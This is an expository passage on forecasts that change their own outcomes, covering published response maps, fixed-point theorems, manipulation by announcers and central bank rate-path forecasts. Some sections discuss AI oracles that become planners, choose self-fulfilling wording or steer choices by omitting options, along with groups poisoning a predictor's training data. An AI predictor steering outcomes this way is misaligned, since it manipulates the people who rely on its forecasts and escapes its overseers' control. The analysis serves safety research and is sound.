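If 30% of drivers use the map, an entry of 70% after a low forecast comes true, and so does an entry of 30% after a high one. More generally, if the share of drivers who use the map, s, is below half, the self-consistent map gives 1 − s after every low forecast and s after every high one.

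The forecast is still never right, because a low forecast brings 70% of drivers and a high one brings 30%. But announcing exactly half now misses by 20 percentage points, compared with 50 when nobody had a map. Drivers who use the map also know the true figure each day, despite the false forecast.

If 60% of drivers use the map, no entry in any row can be right. After a low forecast, everyone takes the bridge if the entry is below half, and only 40% do otherwise. After a high forecast, 60% take the bridge if the entry is below half, and no one does otherwise. The smallest possible error is about 10 points in each row.

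The boundary is at one half because whichever group is larger, map users or other drivers, determines whether traffic is above or below half. While map users are a minority, the forecaster can adjust her entries without changing which side is right. Once they are a majority, their response to the entry determines the side, and they always do the opposite of what the entry leads them to expect.

The party has the opposite problem, because many different maps would be accurate if published. Suppose 60% of guests use the map. After a high forecast, the other 40% come anyway. The map users also come if the entry is 100% and stay home if it is 40%, so either entry would be correct. After a low forecast, the other 40% stay home, so entries of 0% and 60% would both be correct. If the hosts can announce any whole percentage from 0 to 100, the map has 101 rows with two possible correct entries each,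 which gives 2^101, or about 2.5 × 10^30, self-consistent maps.

When everybody uses the map, a simple rule covers all these cases. People respond to the entry M(p) exactly as they used to respond to a forecast of M(p), so

T(M)(p) = R(M(p)).

A map is therefore self-consistent only if every entry is a self-consistent forecast of the original kind. The bridge has no self-consistent forecast, so it has no self-consistent map. The charity has one, so its map has the same entry in every row. The party has two, and the hosts must choose between them in every row. The map was supposed to spare forecasters two problems: a self-consistent forecast may not exist, or there may be several to choose from. Both problems return when the crowd fully believes the map.

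### Smooth reactions

The bridge example fails because drivers switch abruptly at one half. A map with 101 rows is a list of 101 numbers between 0 and 1. If a small change in the printed map never makes the outcomes jump, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one such list is self-consistent. If people look only at the entry for the forecast the newspaper announced, each row is a separate problem with one number. The graph argument from 1954 then works for any number of rows.

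Suppose drivers' thresholds are spread out so that the share who take the bridge is one minus the share they expect. If 60% of drivers believe the map and the other 40% believe the forecast, p, the self-consistent map is 0.625 − 0.25p. For a forecast of 20%, it gives 57.5%. The bridge is then taken by 80% of the drivers who believe the forecast and 42.5% of those who believe the map, which is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 42.5% = 57.5% of all drivers.

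People may also respond to the map as a whole. Some donors might resent learning how easily the newspaper sways them. Suppose that when the newspaper prints a slope of b, a share b of the donors who used to respond to its forecasts stop doing so, and the rest still believe the forecast. The true slope is then 0.5 × (1 − b). If the newspaper prints 0.5, the true slope becomes 0.25, and if it prints 0.25, the true slope becomes 0.375. The printed slope matches the true one only if it is one third, which gives the map 0.2 + p/3.

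These resentful donors change the answer in a way that the earlier donors did not. When donors simply looked up the entry, the map became flatter but still gave 40% after a forecast of 40%. With resentful donors, the self-consistent forecast falls to 30%. Publishing the map can thus change which single number would have been right. (If the map has infinitely many rows and people respond to its whole shape, continuity alone does not guarantee a self-consistent map. A fixed limit on how steep the maps can be is one extra condition that would help.)

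Smoothness doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast is selected. The newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run has a smooth response map with three self-consistent values, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If all the newspaper's readers use the map, any of the three values can go in any row. Requiring that the entries never jump from one row to the next leaves three flat maps, which give a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run whatever the newspaper announces. The newspaper still has to choose one, as it did when it could publish only a number.

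In crowds of trackers, a higher entry in the map never lowers the outcome. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, which Heitzig uses for his sets, therefore applies to maps too, so there is always a lowest and a highest self-consistent map, even if people switch abruptly. If all the guests at a party use the map, the lowest map shows nobody coming after any forecast, and the highest shows everybody coming. The forecaster could then use a fixed rule to choose between the two.

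A forecaster also has to know T to find a self-consistent map. If she can announce 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, she can learn R by trying 11 forecasts. To learn T without any assumption about its form, she would have to try every possible map, and there are 11^11 (about 285 billion) with entries rounded to the nearest tenth. If people look only at the entry for the announced forecast, she needs to try 121 combinations of forecast and entry. Researchers could run a small version of this by adapting Naito and Shirado's game to show groups of players different maps before assigning the predictions.

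### A report that covers its own publication

The party's hosts could try to add the entry the caterer needed, showing what happens if they publish the map itself. Their report would then have to cover the effects of publishing reports as well as the effects of publishing numbers, and a result that the mathematician William Lawvere published in 1969 limits what such reports can do.

Suppose only three reports are possible, and each one gives the state of the bridge after the publication of each of the three.

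| | After A is published | After B is published | After C is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | Full | Empty | Full |
| Report B | Full | Full | Empty |
| Report C | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Drivers who read a report look up what it predicts will happen if it is published. These predictions, on the diagonal of the table, are full for A, full for B and empty for C. Since the drivers do the opposite of what they read, the bridge will be empty after A, empty after B and full after C. No row of the table matches this pattern, because each report is wrong in the column for its own publication.

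A fourth report could match the true pattern in the first three columns, but it would also need an entry for its own publication. The bridge would be empty if that entry were "full" and full if it were "empty". *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) explains with a similar table that adding rows can't fix this, because each new row is wrong at its own diagonal entry.

The general proof takes three lines. Let E(a, x) be the outcome that report a gives for the publication of report x, and suppose that for every function h from reports to outcomes, some report describes h correctly. Let g be any way of reacting to an expected outcome, and define h(x) = g(E(x, x)). This is what happens if people read in report x what will follow x and then react to it. By assumption some report a describes h, so

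E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

The outcome E(a, a) is therefore a fixed point of g. If reports could describe every function from reports to outcomes, every way of reacting to an outcome would have a fixed point. A contrarian reaction, which swaps "full" and "empty", has no fixed point, so reports can't describe every such function. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives Russell's paradox and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, among other results, from the same scheme.

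Higuchi points out that with ordinary sets, complete coverage is possible only if there is just one possible outcome. But a forecaster needs only one report that is true of her own crowd, not a language that can describe every imaginable crowd. The theorem rules out such a report only if her crowd reacts in a way that has no fixed point, as contrarian drivers do. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to a map whose rows are numbers, since the map isn't one of its own rows.

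### Restricting what a report can express

If outcomes are numbers from 0 to 1 and people react continuously, every reaction has a fixed point, and Lawvere's argument produces no contradiction. This led Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, to ask whether continuity is enough for complete coverage. He asked about agents that observe one another and choose between two actions with some probability. Applied to reports, the question is whether there is a space of reports in which similar reports describe similar maps, and in which every continuous map from reports to probabilities has a report that describes it. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere*, proves that no such space exists, so a language of reports cannot describe some maps even when people always react continuously.

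Continuity is also a strong assumption about people. One commenter on Garrabrant's post gives the example of Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player's best choice switches abruptly when she thinks her opponent's chance of choosing heads passes 50%, so players whose choices change continuously with their beliefs can't always play perfectly. The drivers at the bridge also switch abruptly, so assuming continuity excludes the people who cause the problem.

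Randomness can make a prediction consistent with its own effects in cases where continuity can't. A reflective oracle is a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. One such question is whether a program will output "yes" with a probability above p. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to take the bridge, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program takes the bridge with a probability of exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

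*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Sam Eisenstat, 2017) proves that, with such an oracle, a single function can list every map from numbered reports to probabilities that programs using the oracle can compute. A newspaper can't easily use this solution, because the oracle gives different answers to the same question on different occasions, while all drivers read the same printed entry. If all drivers used the map, and those who expected exactly half of the traffic tossed coins, an entry of 50% would come true in every row, but the drivers decide whether to do this.

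Another way to get complete coverage is to allow only reactions that build on what a report contains. Higuchi describes such a system, where a report is a set of instructions such as "always output 4" and "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". Adding to the input can add outputs but never remove one. Every reaction the system permits has a report that describes it. The system would fit a town that takes more precautions as warnings accumulate, such as closing the school once a report contains both a flood warning and a road closure. It wouldn't fit the bridge, because drivers stay away when they read that others are coming.

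A forecaster can also make her map less precise. If 60% of drivers use the map, she could print "between 40% and 100%" after a low forecast and "between 0% and 60%" after a high one. Both ranges are true however map users interpret them, because the other drivers' behaviour sets the lower limit of the first range and the upper limit of the second. This applies Heitzig's requirement for sets to each row of a map. His discussion seems to be the closest in the literature to the problem of publishing the responses themselves, although he rejects a bare list of possible outcomes. The ranges are wide, but they still distinguish a low forecast from a high one. As more drivers use the map, the ranges widen until both run from 0% to 100%.

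### Readers who reason about the forecaster

The discussion so far has assumed that readers only look up entries in the map. Investors who read a central bank's map may also consider how the bank expects them to interpret it. Game theorists have studied this kind of reasoning, and one of their results suggests that it has the same kind of limit.

In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler define an assumption as a person's strongest belief, the one that implies all her others. They show that this situation is impossible: Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

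If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is true, so in her view his assumption is right, which contradicts her belief. If she doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so in her view his assumption is wrong, which is also a contradiction.

Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem concerns models that list the possible states of mind of two players, Ann and Bob. If the players can express their beliefs in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some"), then every such model has a statement about one player that is true in some state but that the other player never assumes. Brandenburger and Keisler call this a hole. There is always a hole at one of a handful of fairly simple statements, such as "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

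They interpret the theorem as a limit that applies when players have the same tools as the analyst who studies them. Publishing a response map similarly gives the people being modeled the forecaster's model of them, so a complete model of their beliefs would have to include their beliefs about the map.

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, prove that the connection with Lawvere is exact. Combining Ann's beliefs about Bob with Bob's beliefs about Ann produces a single table relating Ann's states of mind to one another, and Lawvere's argument applies to that table. It also applies to longer chains, such as Ann's beliefs about Bob's beliefs about Carol's beliefs. A bank would therefore gain nothing by adding a step and publishing a map of how investors will react to analysts' views of the bank.

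The parallel with forecasts is looser than the one between the two theorems. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that certain beliefs can't all exist in one model, while a forecaster wants to know what people will do. Their result also seems to depend on their strict definition of an assumption, which specifies exactly what a person considers possible. In some cases where ordinary beliefs replace assumptions, there are models in which players can hold every belief they can express.

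Complete models also exist if the players' language has no word for "not". Abramsky and Zvesper trace this to the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies because every operation definable in such a language is monotone. The same theorem guarantees that a crowd of trackers has a self-consistent map. It doesn't cover contrarians in either setting, because their reaction is a negation.

### Maps of maps

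A forecaster might try to avoid circularity by numbering her maps. Let M₀ be the map that is accurate before anyone has read one, M₁ the map that is accurate once people have read M₀, M₂ the one that is accurate once they have read M₁, and so on.

Whether this helps depends on whether the sequence settles. For the charity with donors who look up the entry, the sequence begins 0.2 + 0.5p, 0.3 + 0.25p, 0.35 + 0.125p. No numbered map is exactly true after publication, but by M₃ no entry is off by more than two percentage points. At the bridge with 30% map users, M₁ is already self-consistent. With 60%, the sequence never settles and alternates between M₀, which gives 100% after a low forecast and 0% after a high one, and M₁, which gives 40% and 60%.

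The game theorist Nigel Howard built a hierarchy of this kind in the 1960s to resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Howard let a player's strategy depend on the other's move, and let a meta-strategy depend on the other's strategy.

The first player then has four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player's move, or do the opposite. The second player has 16 meta-strategies, because she can answer each of the four with either move. If the first player copies and the second cooperates only with a player who copies, both cooperate and neither can gain by switching alone. If the first player could then choose one of her four strategies in response to each of the 16 meta-strategies, she would have more than four billion options.

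The resemblance to published maps is that R describes how people respond to a forecast, and T describes how that response changes with the map. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* examines a hierarchy much like Howard's, in which the players' strategies lead to a definite pair of actions if one player is exactly one level above the other. The main weakness it identifies is that the hierarchy has no natural place for two players on the same level. If two identical players each try to work out the other's level and go one higher, they will loop without end. A forecaster with an unpublished map is one level above her readers, but they catch up when she publishes it.

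*My take on higher-order game theory* handles players on the same level by looking for a fixed point at every level. It suggests that the hierarchy ends at infinity if players may use only strategies that are continuous in a sense suited to computation. A comment under the post adds that without this restriction the levels continue past infinity, and players on the same level may have no equilibrium. Abramsky and Zvesper describe a similar pattern for beliefs about beliefs. In two well-behaved settings the hierarchy is complete after one infinite sequence of steps, but for plain sets it takes at least a second. Numbering the maps therefore doesn't remove the need for a fixed point. The sequence either approaches one, as it does for the charity, or continues without end.

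Numbered maps are more useful if each goes to different people. The newspaper could print M₀ for donors and send M₁, 0.3 + 0.25p, to the charity's accountant. M₁ is true as long as donors don't see it, and the accountant can use it to plan.

### Keeping the readership small

Limiting the readership also works in the bridge example, since a self-consistent map exists whenever fewer than half of drivers use it. But other drivers will want the map too, because map users do better whether the forecast is low or high. If 30% of drivers use the map, a low forecast leads the others to expect a quiet bridge and fill it, while map users stay away. After a high forecast, the others avoid the bridge, so it is quiet and only map users take it.

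If reading the map takes most drivers more effort than a quiet crossing is worth, the share who use it can stay below half and the printed map can remain true. If a traffic app shows the map's entry next to each forecast, reading it takes no effort. Once all drivers use the entry, they fill the bridge if the entry is below half and leave it empty otherwise.

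## Who chooses the outcome once the map is known

The newspaper's map, R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, gives the charity appeal's chance of success after each possible forecast p. An editor who wants the appeal to succeed can pick the forecast that makes success most likely, which is 100%. The appeal then has a 70% chance, so the forecast is false, and she knew that when she chose it. If she allows herself only true forecasts, she must announce 40%, which gives the appeal a 40% chance.

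### From a map to a plan

The same search works for any goal.

| What the editor wants | Best announcement | Appeal's chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| The appeal to succeed | 100% | 70% |
| The appeal to fail | 0% | 20% |
| The smallest squared error | 0% | 20% |
| A true forecast | 40% | 40% |

An editor paid for accuracy therefore prints the same number as one who wants the charity to fail.

The editor still exaggerates if she cares about accuracy as well as the appeal. Suppose she maximises the appeal's chance minus λ times the squared gap between her forecast and that chance. Her best announcement is then 0.4 + 1/λ, capped at 100%, so she exaggerates less as λ grows but never stops entirely. When λ = 5, she announces 60% and the appeal's chance is 50%. When λ = 100, she announces 41%.

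Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, distinguish forecasting from steering in this way. If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, someone who minimises the loss 1 − y cares only about the outcome, because the forecast doesn't appear in the formula. Anyone who knows the map and has a finite list of possible announcements can find the best one for any loss by checking each one.

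People with opposite goals can use the same map. In a school version of an example by Kim and Perdomo, half the pupils work harder if their teacher predicts that they will pass, and the other half work harder if she predicts that they will fail. A pupil has an 80% chance of passing if she gets the prediction that makes her work harder, and a 20% chance otherwise. A teacher who knows which prediction motivates each pupil can get 80% of them to pass. Someone who wanted them to fail could reverse every prediction and lower the pass rate to 20%.

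An inaccurate map can still be enough for steering if it predicts how well different rules for choosing announcements would serve different goals. Take a set of goals and a set of such rules. Suppose an estimated map predicts to within ε how well each rule in the set would serve each goal, and is equally accurate about the rules that people would derive from the map itself. Kim and Perdomo prove that the rule derived for each goal is then at most 2ε worse than the best rule in the set. They call such a map a performative omnipredictor. Its complexity depends on the goals, the rules and the number of possible announcements, but not on how complicated people's real reactions are.

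Such an estimate can be wrong in many rows if the errors average out in these tests. Steering outcomes well can therefore be easier than publishing a map in which every row is right. But Kim and Perdomo's learning method needs data from randomly assigned predictions, and a formula of the wrong shape can still miss every effect. In the school example, a formula that adds the effect of the pupil's type to the effect of the prediction would give every pupil a 50% chance, as if predictions made no difference.

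Designers of AI oracles use the same two components. Holtman models an oracle as an agent whose only actions are the answers it can display. It combines a model of what would follow each answer with a formula that scores the results. If its designers score outcomes instead of accuracy, they turn the oracle into a planner. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) likewise concludes that developers who specified desirable outcomes and rewarded predictions that produced them would essentially be building an agent.

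An honest predictor doesn't prevent this. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees, which concern goals arising inside the predictor, do not rule out its use in an agentic system. They also exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor from their safety argument.

### When several forecasts are true

A rule against false forecasts doesn't always remove the choice. The party's hosts can truthfully announce that everyone will come. If a neighbour who wanted a quiet night controlled the announcement, he could truthfully say that nobody will. In the bank-run example, a regulator would choose the forecast of 10%, while a trader who had bet against the bank would choose 90%. If the charity has the rich patron who backs any appeal whose forecast is at least 70%, a scrupulous editor can choose between 40% and 80%.

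Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on people refusing to bring about a bad outcome that has been forecast. First, people can reject only the futures that look bad to them, so a search for predictable futures may turn up ones that merely look good. Second, people may fulfil a forecast they dislike. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, each shareholder does better by selling, although all of them would prefer the price to rise.

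### How far an announcement can move people

How much the choice of announcement matters depends on the announcer's influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of it for firms that run predictive systems:

P = sup over actions f of (1/|U|) Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ],

where the sum runs over every participant u in a population U. Here z(u) is the data about that participant as things stand, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. Performative power is thus the largest average change that the firm could cause with any action open to it.

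In the newspaper example, we can treat the appeal's chance of success as the data. If the paper prints 40%, switching to 100% would raise the chance by 30 percentage points and switching to 0% would lower it by 20, so the paper's power is 30 points. If half the responsive donors stopped trusting the paper, the accurate forecast would be about 27%, and the paper could raise the chance by at most about 18 points. The party's hosts have a power of 100 points.

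Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm's power, P, limits how much it can gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The gain over fitting a model to existing data is at most 4LP, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm without this power to a seller who has to accept the market price. The actual gain can be far below the limit. In the newspaper example, the limit is 1.2, but the newspaper gains only 0.04 by announcing 0% instead of 40%.

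A researcher can put a lower bound on a firm's power by measuring the effect of one action the firm could take. Search engines, for example, order advertisements partly by their predicted performance. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study in which an advertisement got 0.48 more clicks per hundred displays in the top slot than in the second, an increase of 21% over the second slot's average. A search engine that could swap the top two advertisements for everyone has at least that much power over clicks, provided that one user's clicks don't affect another's.

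Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the idea to a European competition case about Google's treatment of rival shopping sites. In online experiments, consistently ranking a result lower cut traffic to the top position by as much as 66%. They use a somewhat smaller average effect, along with assumptions about how many visitors come through Google and how often the rival ranks near the top, to calculate that Google could influence about 30% of the rival's traffic. The assumed shares are illustrative, but the calculation shows that control over a page matters only to the extent that people arrive through it.

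Knowing the map can let a firm pass costs on to other people, though Hardt and colleagues stress that power isn't the same as harm. In their example, a firm accepts everyone above a threshold. Suppose a foundation offers a scholarship worth $2,000 to applicants, tutoring raises a test score by one point for every $100, and the foundation wants only applicants who would score at least 60 without tutoring. If it sets the pass mark at 60, the scholarship would cover the tutoring needed by anyone who would have scored 40 or more. A foundation that knows this sets the pass mark at 80 and gets exactly the applicants it wanted, but an applicant who would have scored 60 now has to spend $2,000 on tutoring to win the $2,000 scholarship.

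### The case for giving people the choice

When an oracle publishes one of several true forecasts, nobody can be held to account for the choice. If officials receive the whole map and announce one forecast from it, journalists can ask why they chose that forecast, and voters can remove them from office.

Readers of a published map can also see what an announcement is meant to do. A donor might read a forecast of 100% and then see in the map that announcing 100% gives the appeal a 70% chance of success. She would then know that the forecast is false and that the newspaper probably wants her to donate.

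Knowing the map makes the false forecast less effective. If every donor responds to the map's entry of 70% instead of the forecast, the appeal's chance of success is only 55%. In this example, an editor who wants to steer donors does best to keep the map secret.

The party's hosts lose no power by publishing their map, because both of their forecasts remain true even when every guest has read it. But the guests can now see that the hosts had a choice, and can complain if the hosts cancel a party that would have gone ahead.

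### The case against

Without a map, people who want to manipulate a crowd have to guess how it will react, and they may guess wrong. An official who wanted more drivers to use the bridge might announce that it was popular, which would keep drivers away. With the map, he would know to announce the opposite. A partisan pollster could also use it to find which false figure would help her candidate most, and whether a modest exaggeration would work as well as a large one.

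Accountability may come too late to stop this. Voters can't reverse an election when they learn that a pollster chose her figure for its effect, and a candidate who won because of it has little reason to investigate. Many readers will also never look at the map. If only 30% of donors look up the newspaper's entry and the rest believe its forecast of 100%, the appeal's chance is 65.5%, not far below the 70% the editor could get by keeping the map secret.

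Searching for the best outcome can also go wrong when everyone means well, because a map can only predict what someone will record. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a model that predicts what cameras will show. A planner who used it to choose the action that made the most people happy might pick one that only made people look happy on camera. Likewise, a hospital that searched its map for the announcement that led to the shortest waiting list might choose one that discouraged sick people from joining the list.

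The predictor can still influence the choice through the rows it lists. If it left out every forecast above 60%, the charity's editor wouldn't learn about the rich patron. She would announce 60%, giving the appeal a 50% chance, although announcing 80% would have given it an 80% chance and made the forecast true. Holtman warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answers may choose wording that makes them self-fulfilling. A map with long verbal entries would give the predictor that freedom in every row.

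Small errors matter most when two options are nearly equal. Suppose one announcement would give a flood-defence plan a 70% chance of approval and another would give it 69.8%, but the second would also lead the council to build the defences in a different town. An error of 0.3 percentage points in one entry could decide which town gets them, and no one could detect the error from any record of outcomes.

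Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. This argument is weaker when one wrong row can determine an important decision.

These objections are strongest where nobody would otherwise have worked out the map. If a forecaster has already worked it out to find a self-consistent forecast, she can still use it to steer the outcome when she keeps it private, and readers can't tell that she is doing so.

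### Limits on using the map

One safeguard is to release the map and the announcement only to the public at large, so nobody gets an early copy or a personal forecast. In the school example, a single prediction for all the pupils would help half of them and hurt the other half, leaving the pass rate at 50%. Individual predictions could raise it to 80% or lower it to 20%. Hardt and colleagues similarly prove that a monopoly that accepts or rejects people has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person.

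Publishing the map to everyone doesn't help when a single public announcement is enough to move the crowd, as at the party. It can also do harm, because a map that shows how easily a forecast could start a bank run may worry depositors who had never thought about one.

Another safeguard is to allow only self-consistent announcements. This rules out the charity editor's 100%, but it leaves the hosts of the party free to choose and forbids every forecast for the bridge. Heitzig proposes fixing in advance a rule for choosing among true forecasts, which would move the choice from the hosts to whoever wrote the rule.

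Allowing only self-consistent forecasts can also rule out better outcomes. For the reservoir with R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the only self-consistent forecast is 40%. A false forecast of 100% would cut the chance of running dry to 10%, at least until households stopped believing the water company. The company might reasonably accept the higher risk to keep households' trust, but it should know how much higher the risk is.

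Enforcement is even harder when there is only one outcome. If the newspaper forecasts 40% for one appeal and the appeal succeeds, the result doesn't show whether the true chance was 40% or 70%. A regulator would need the map, or the results of many similar appeals, to tell.

That is a reason to separate the people who compute the map from those who make the announcement. A statistics office could publish the map before a minister chose which forecast to announce, so that anyone could compare her announcement with the map's entry for it. Holtman makes a similar division inside a machine by judging the learning system only on how well its model matches the world, without considering the reward function.

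How well this division works depends on how independent the office is. If the minister can dismiss its head, or commission new maps until one suits her, she controls both jobs. Even an independent office may know which row she is likely to pick and bias its entries to influence the result. Hudson suggests asking two offices and paying each according to how much it outperforms the other. This would discourage such bias where the offices have the same information, but it would do less to prevent it in rows that nobody tests.

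The people in the data can also influence a predictor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a group that makes up a share α of the population and plants a signal in its data, such as an unusual phrase in product listings, together with the label it wants the firm's model to learn. If the signal otherwise appears in a share ξ of cases, and the firm learns the best possible model from the data, the group succeeds with probability at least

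1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

If 1% of sellers use a phrase that would otherwise appear in one listing in 10,000, they succeed at least 99% of the time. The more a favourable prediction raises sales, the more the sellers gain. This method gives ordinary people some power over a platform, but it would also let an organised minority distort a statistics office's map of how the outcome depends on the forecast.

Competition between announcers limits steering without anyone having to police it. Morgenstern recognised in 1928 that a monopoly forecast has more influence than several competing ones. If two newspapers each reach half the donors, either can raise the appeal's chance by only 15 points alone. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two firms offering the same service are enough to reduce each firm's power to zero, because people go to whichever firm demands less of them. This would work with forecasts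 only if readers switched just as easily to the more honest newspaper.

Competition also reduces the distortion that comes from paying for accuracy. A single newspaper that minimises its squared error announces 0%. If two newspapers share the donors equally and neither can gain by changing its own forecast, both announce 30%, and the appeal's chance is 35%. With ten newspapers, the forecast and the chance are both about 39%, close to the self-consistent 40%. An owner who bought all ten could have them announce 0% again.

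## Central bank forecasts on alternative interest-rate paths

No one is nearly as well placed as a central bank to announce its future decisions, and the bank also controls the interest rate on which its other forecasts depend. Most central banks try to keep inflation near a target, often 2% a year, mainly by setting the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that affects the cost of other loans. A change in the rate takes a year or more to have its full effect, so the bank needs an inflation forecast before it chooses a rate. But inflation depends on the rate, so the forecast has to assume one. Some central banks have published these conditional forecasts every few months since the 1990s, making this the longest-running trial of the idea.

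The assumption covers a path of rates, usually for two or three years. The bank acts only on the first step, because its committee meets again within weeks and can decide afresh. The rest of the path is an announcement, but announcing it also has effects. A two-year loan costs roughly the average of the policy rates that lenders expect over that time. If the rate is 4% and lenders expect it to stay there, the loan costs about 4%. If the bank publishes a path that falls to 3% after a year, and lenders believe it, the loan costs about 3.5% today, before the bank has changed its rate. The path alone therefore doesn't fully specify a forecast, as Galí, and Laséen and Svensson, found.

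### Constant rates, market rates and the bank's own path

Until 2004 the Bank of England forecast inflation as if the rate would stay wherever its committee had just put it. Woodford (2013), in *Forward Guidance by Inflation-Targeting Central Banks*, describes the procedure as choosing the rate i for which

F(i) = π*,

where F(i) is forecast inflation eight quarters ahead if the rate stays at i, and π* is the target. Readers could check the decision by seeing whether the inflation forecast crossed the target at the two-year mark. The committee never had to discuss its future decisions.

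In February 2004 the committee set the interest rate at 4%. The forecast that assumed the rate would stay there showed inflation reaching 2% after eight quarters and then continuing to rise. As Woodford points out, the committee could therefore expect that, a year later, inflation would be on course to exceed 2% within two years, giving it reason to raise the rate. The forecast was thus evidence against the assumption that the rate would stay at 4%. It may still have been right about what would happen at a constant rate, but it was a poor guide to what would actually happen.

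In August 2004 the Bank switched its main assumption to the market path, the path implied by the prices of interest-rate contracts. The European Central Bank and the Reserve Bank of Australia also use market expectations. A market path can rise or fall, so it is usually more plausible than a constant rate, and the bank still doesn't have to reveal its own plans. But the forecast covers only one path, so if forecast inflation misses the target, readers learn that the committee should choose a different path but not which one. Even if forecast inflation hits the target, the committee may not expect to follow the market path.

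A central bank can also forecast its own interest-rate decisions. New Zealand's central bank began publishing a rate path in 1997, Norway's Norges Bank in 2005 and Sweden's Riksbank in 2007, according to *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy* (Witmer and Jain, 2026). Such a path is meant to be a self-consistent forecast.

The bank still needs a way to choose the path, and picking its favourite at each meeting doesn't work. Suppose a bank announces strict policy for the year after next, because firms that expect it will raise prices less now. Once that year arrives, the firms have already held back, and the committee has less reason to be strict. It would then choose a looser path, even if nothing unexpected had happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument about economic policy in general in 1977. Woodford concludes that a bank should instead apply the same criterion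 to every future date. Norges Bank came close to this in 2005 and 2006, when it published criteria for a good path. One was that inflation and output should stay in reasonable proportion as they returned to normal. Woodford writes this as

(inflation − target) + φ × output gap = 0.

If φ is 0.5, output must be 2% below normal at any date when forecast inflation is one point above target. A committee that applied the same criterion a year later would stay on the same path unless something had changed. Like Heitzig's rule for oracles, the criterion limits the forecaster's freedom before she sees the options.

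### Forecasts for more than one path

A bank using any of the three conventions can publish forecasts for more than one path. Since August 2004 the Bank of England has published forecasts on a constant rate as well as on the market path, so readers can see how the forecast depends on the rate. Suppose the market path averages 3.25% and leads to inflation of 2.2% in two years, while a constant 4% leads to 1.9%. If the relationship is linear, each extra percentage point on the average rate lowers inflation by 0.4 points, and an average of 3.75% would bring inflation to 2%.

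That calculation depends only on the average rate. Witmer and Jain of the Bank of Canada note that something close to the average matters most in their bank's models, so several paths can produce the same inflation forecast. In other models, the timing matters a good deal.

The Riksbank went further in its older reports, which regularly showed what would happen if the policy rate, then called the repo rate, followed a different path from the one its board had chosen. Lars Svensson, who sat on the board from 2007 to 2013, used such comparisons to argue for lower rates. For each path, he calculated the mean squared gap, the average squared distance between a forecast and its desired level. The following example uses invented forecasts for three years, with an inflation target of 2%.

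| | Main path | Lower path |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inflation | 1.4%, 1.6%, 1.8% | 1.6%, 1.9%, 2.1% |
| Unemployment above its sustainable rate | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 points | 1.3, 0.6, 0.1 points |
| Mean squared gap, inflation | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Mean squared gap, unemployment | 1.17 | 0.69 |

The lower path is better on both measures, so board members who disagree about the relative importance of inflation and unemployment should still prefer it. This is the strongest argument for publishing several rows, because the main path alone would not show that a better one existed. But neither measure includes household debt, and other members of the Riksbank's board worried that low rates would encourage households to borrow too much. They could also doubt the forecasts for a path that the bank was not going to follow.

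Svensson proposed in 2007 that committee members agree on a formula for ranking paths and then vote. Woodford objects that a fixed formula doesn't solve the problem Kydland and Prescott described, because even a single official who used the same formula and the same correct model every year would abandon last year's path.

Norges Bank regularly shows what its model would forecast if the bank added new information but kept the rate path from its previous report. If that forecast puts inflation well above the target, readers can see why the bank has raised its path. Norges Bank also compares its forecast with one that uses a simple formula to set the rate from economic conditions. New Zealand's central bank publishes a single path with no range around it, arguing that one central projection makes the discussion simpler. It occasionally adds a scenario for a particular risk, with its own rate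 path.

Staff at the US Federal Reserve have privately given policymakers forecasts on alternative rate paths. *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020* (Herbst, Konzem and Scofield, 2026) reproduces part of a table of these forecasts from November 1999. The staff's main forecast for economic growth in 2001 was 3.5%, but they forecast 4.1% if the policy rate stayed flat and 2.7% if policy was tighter. The table became public only years later, when it could no longer affect what people expected.

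### Scenarios about energy, tariffs and demand

Most of the scenarios that central banks publish vary something the bank doesn't control, such as energy prices, tariffs or how much households save. A forecast on another rate path instead shows how the outlook would change if the bank acted differently.

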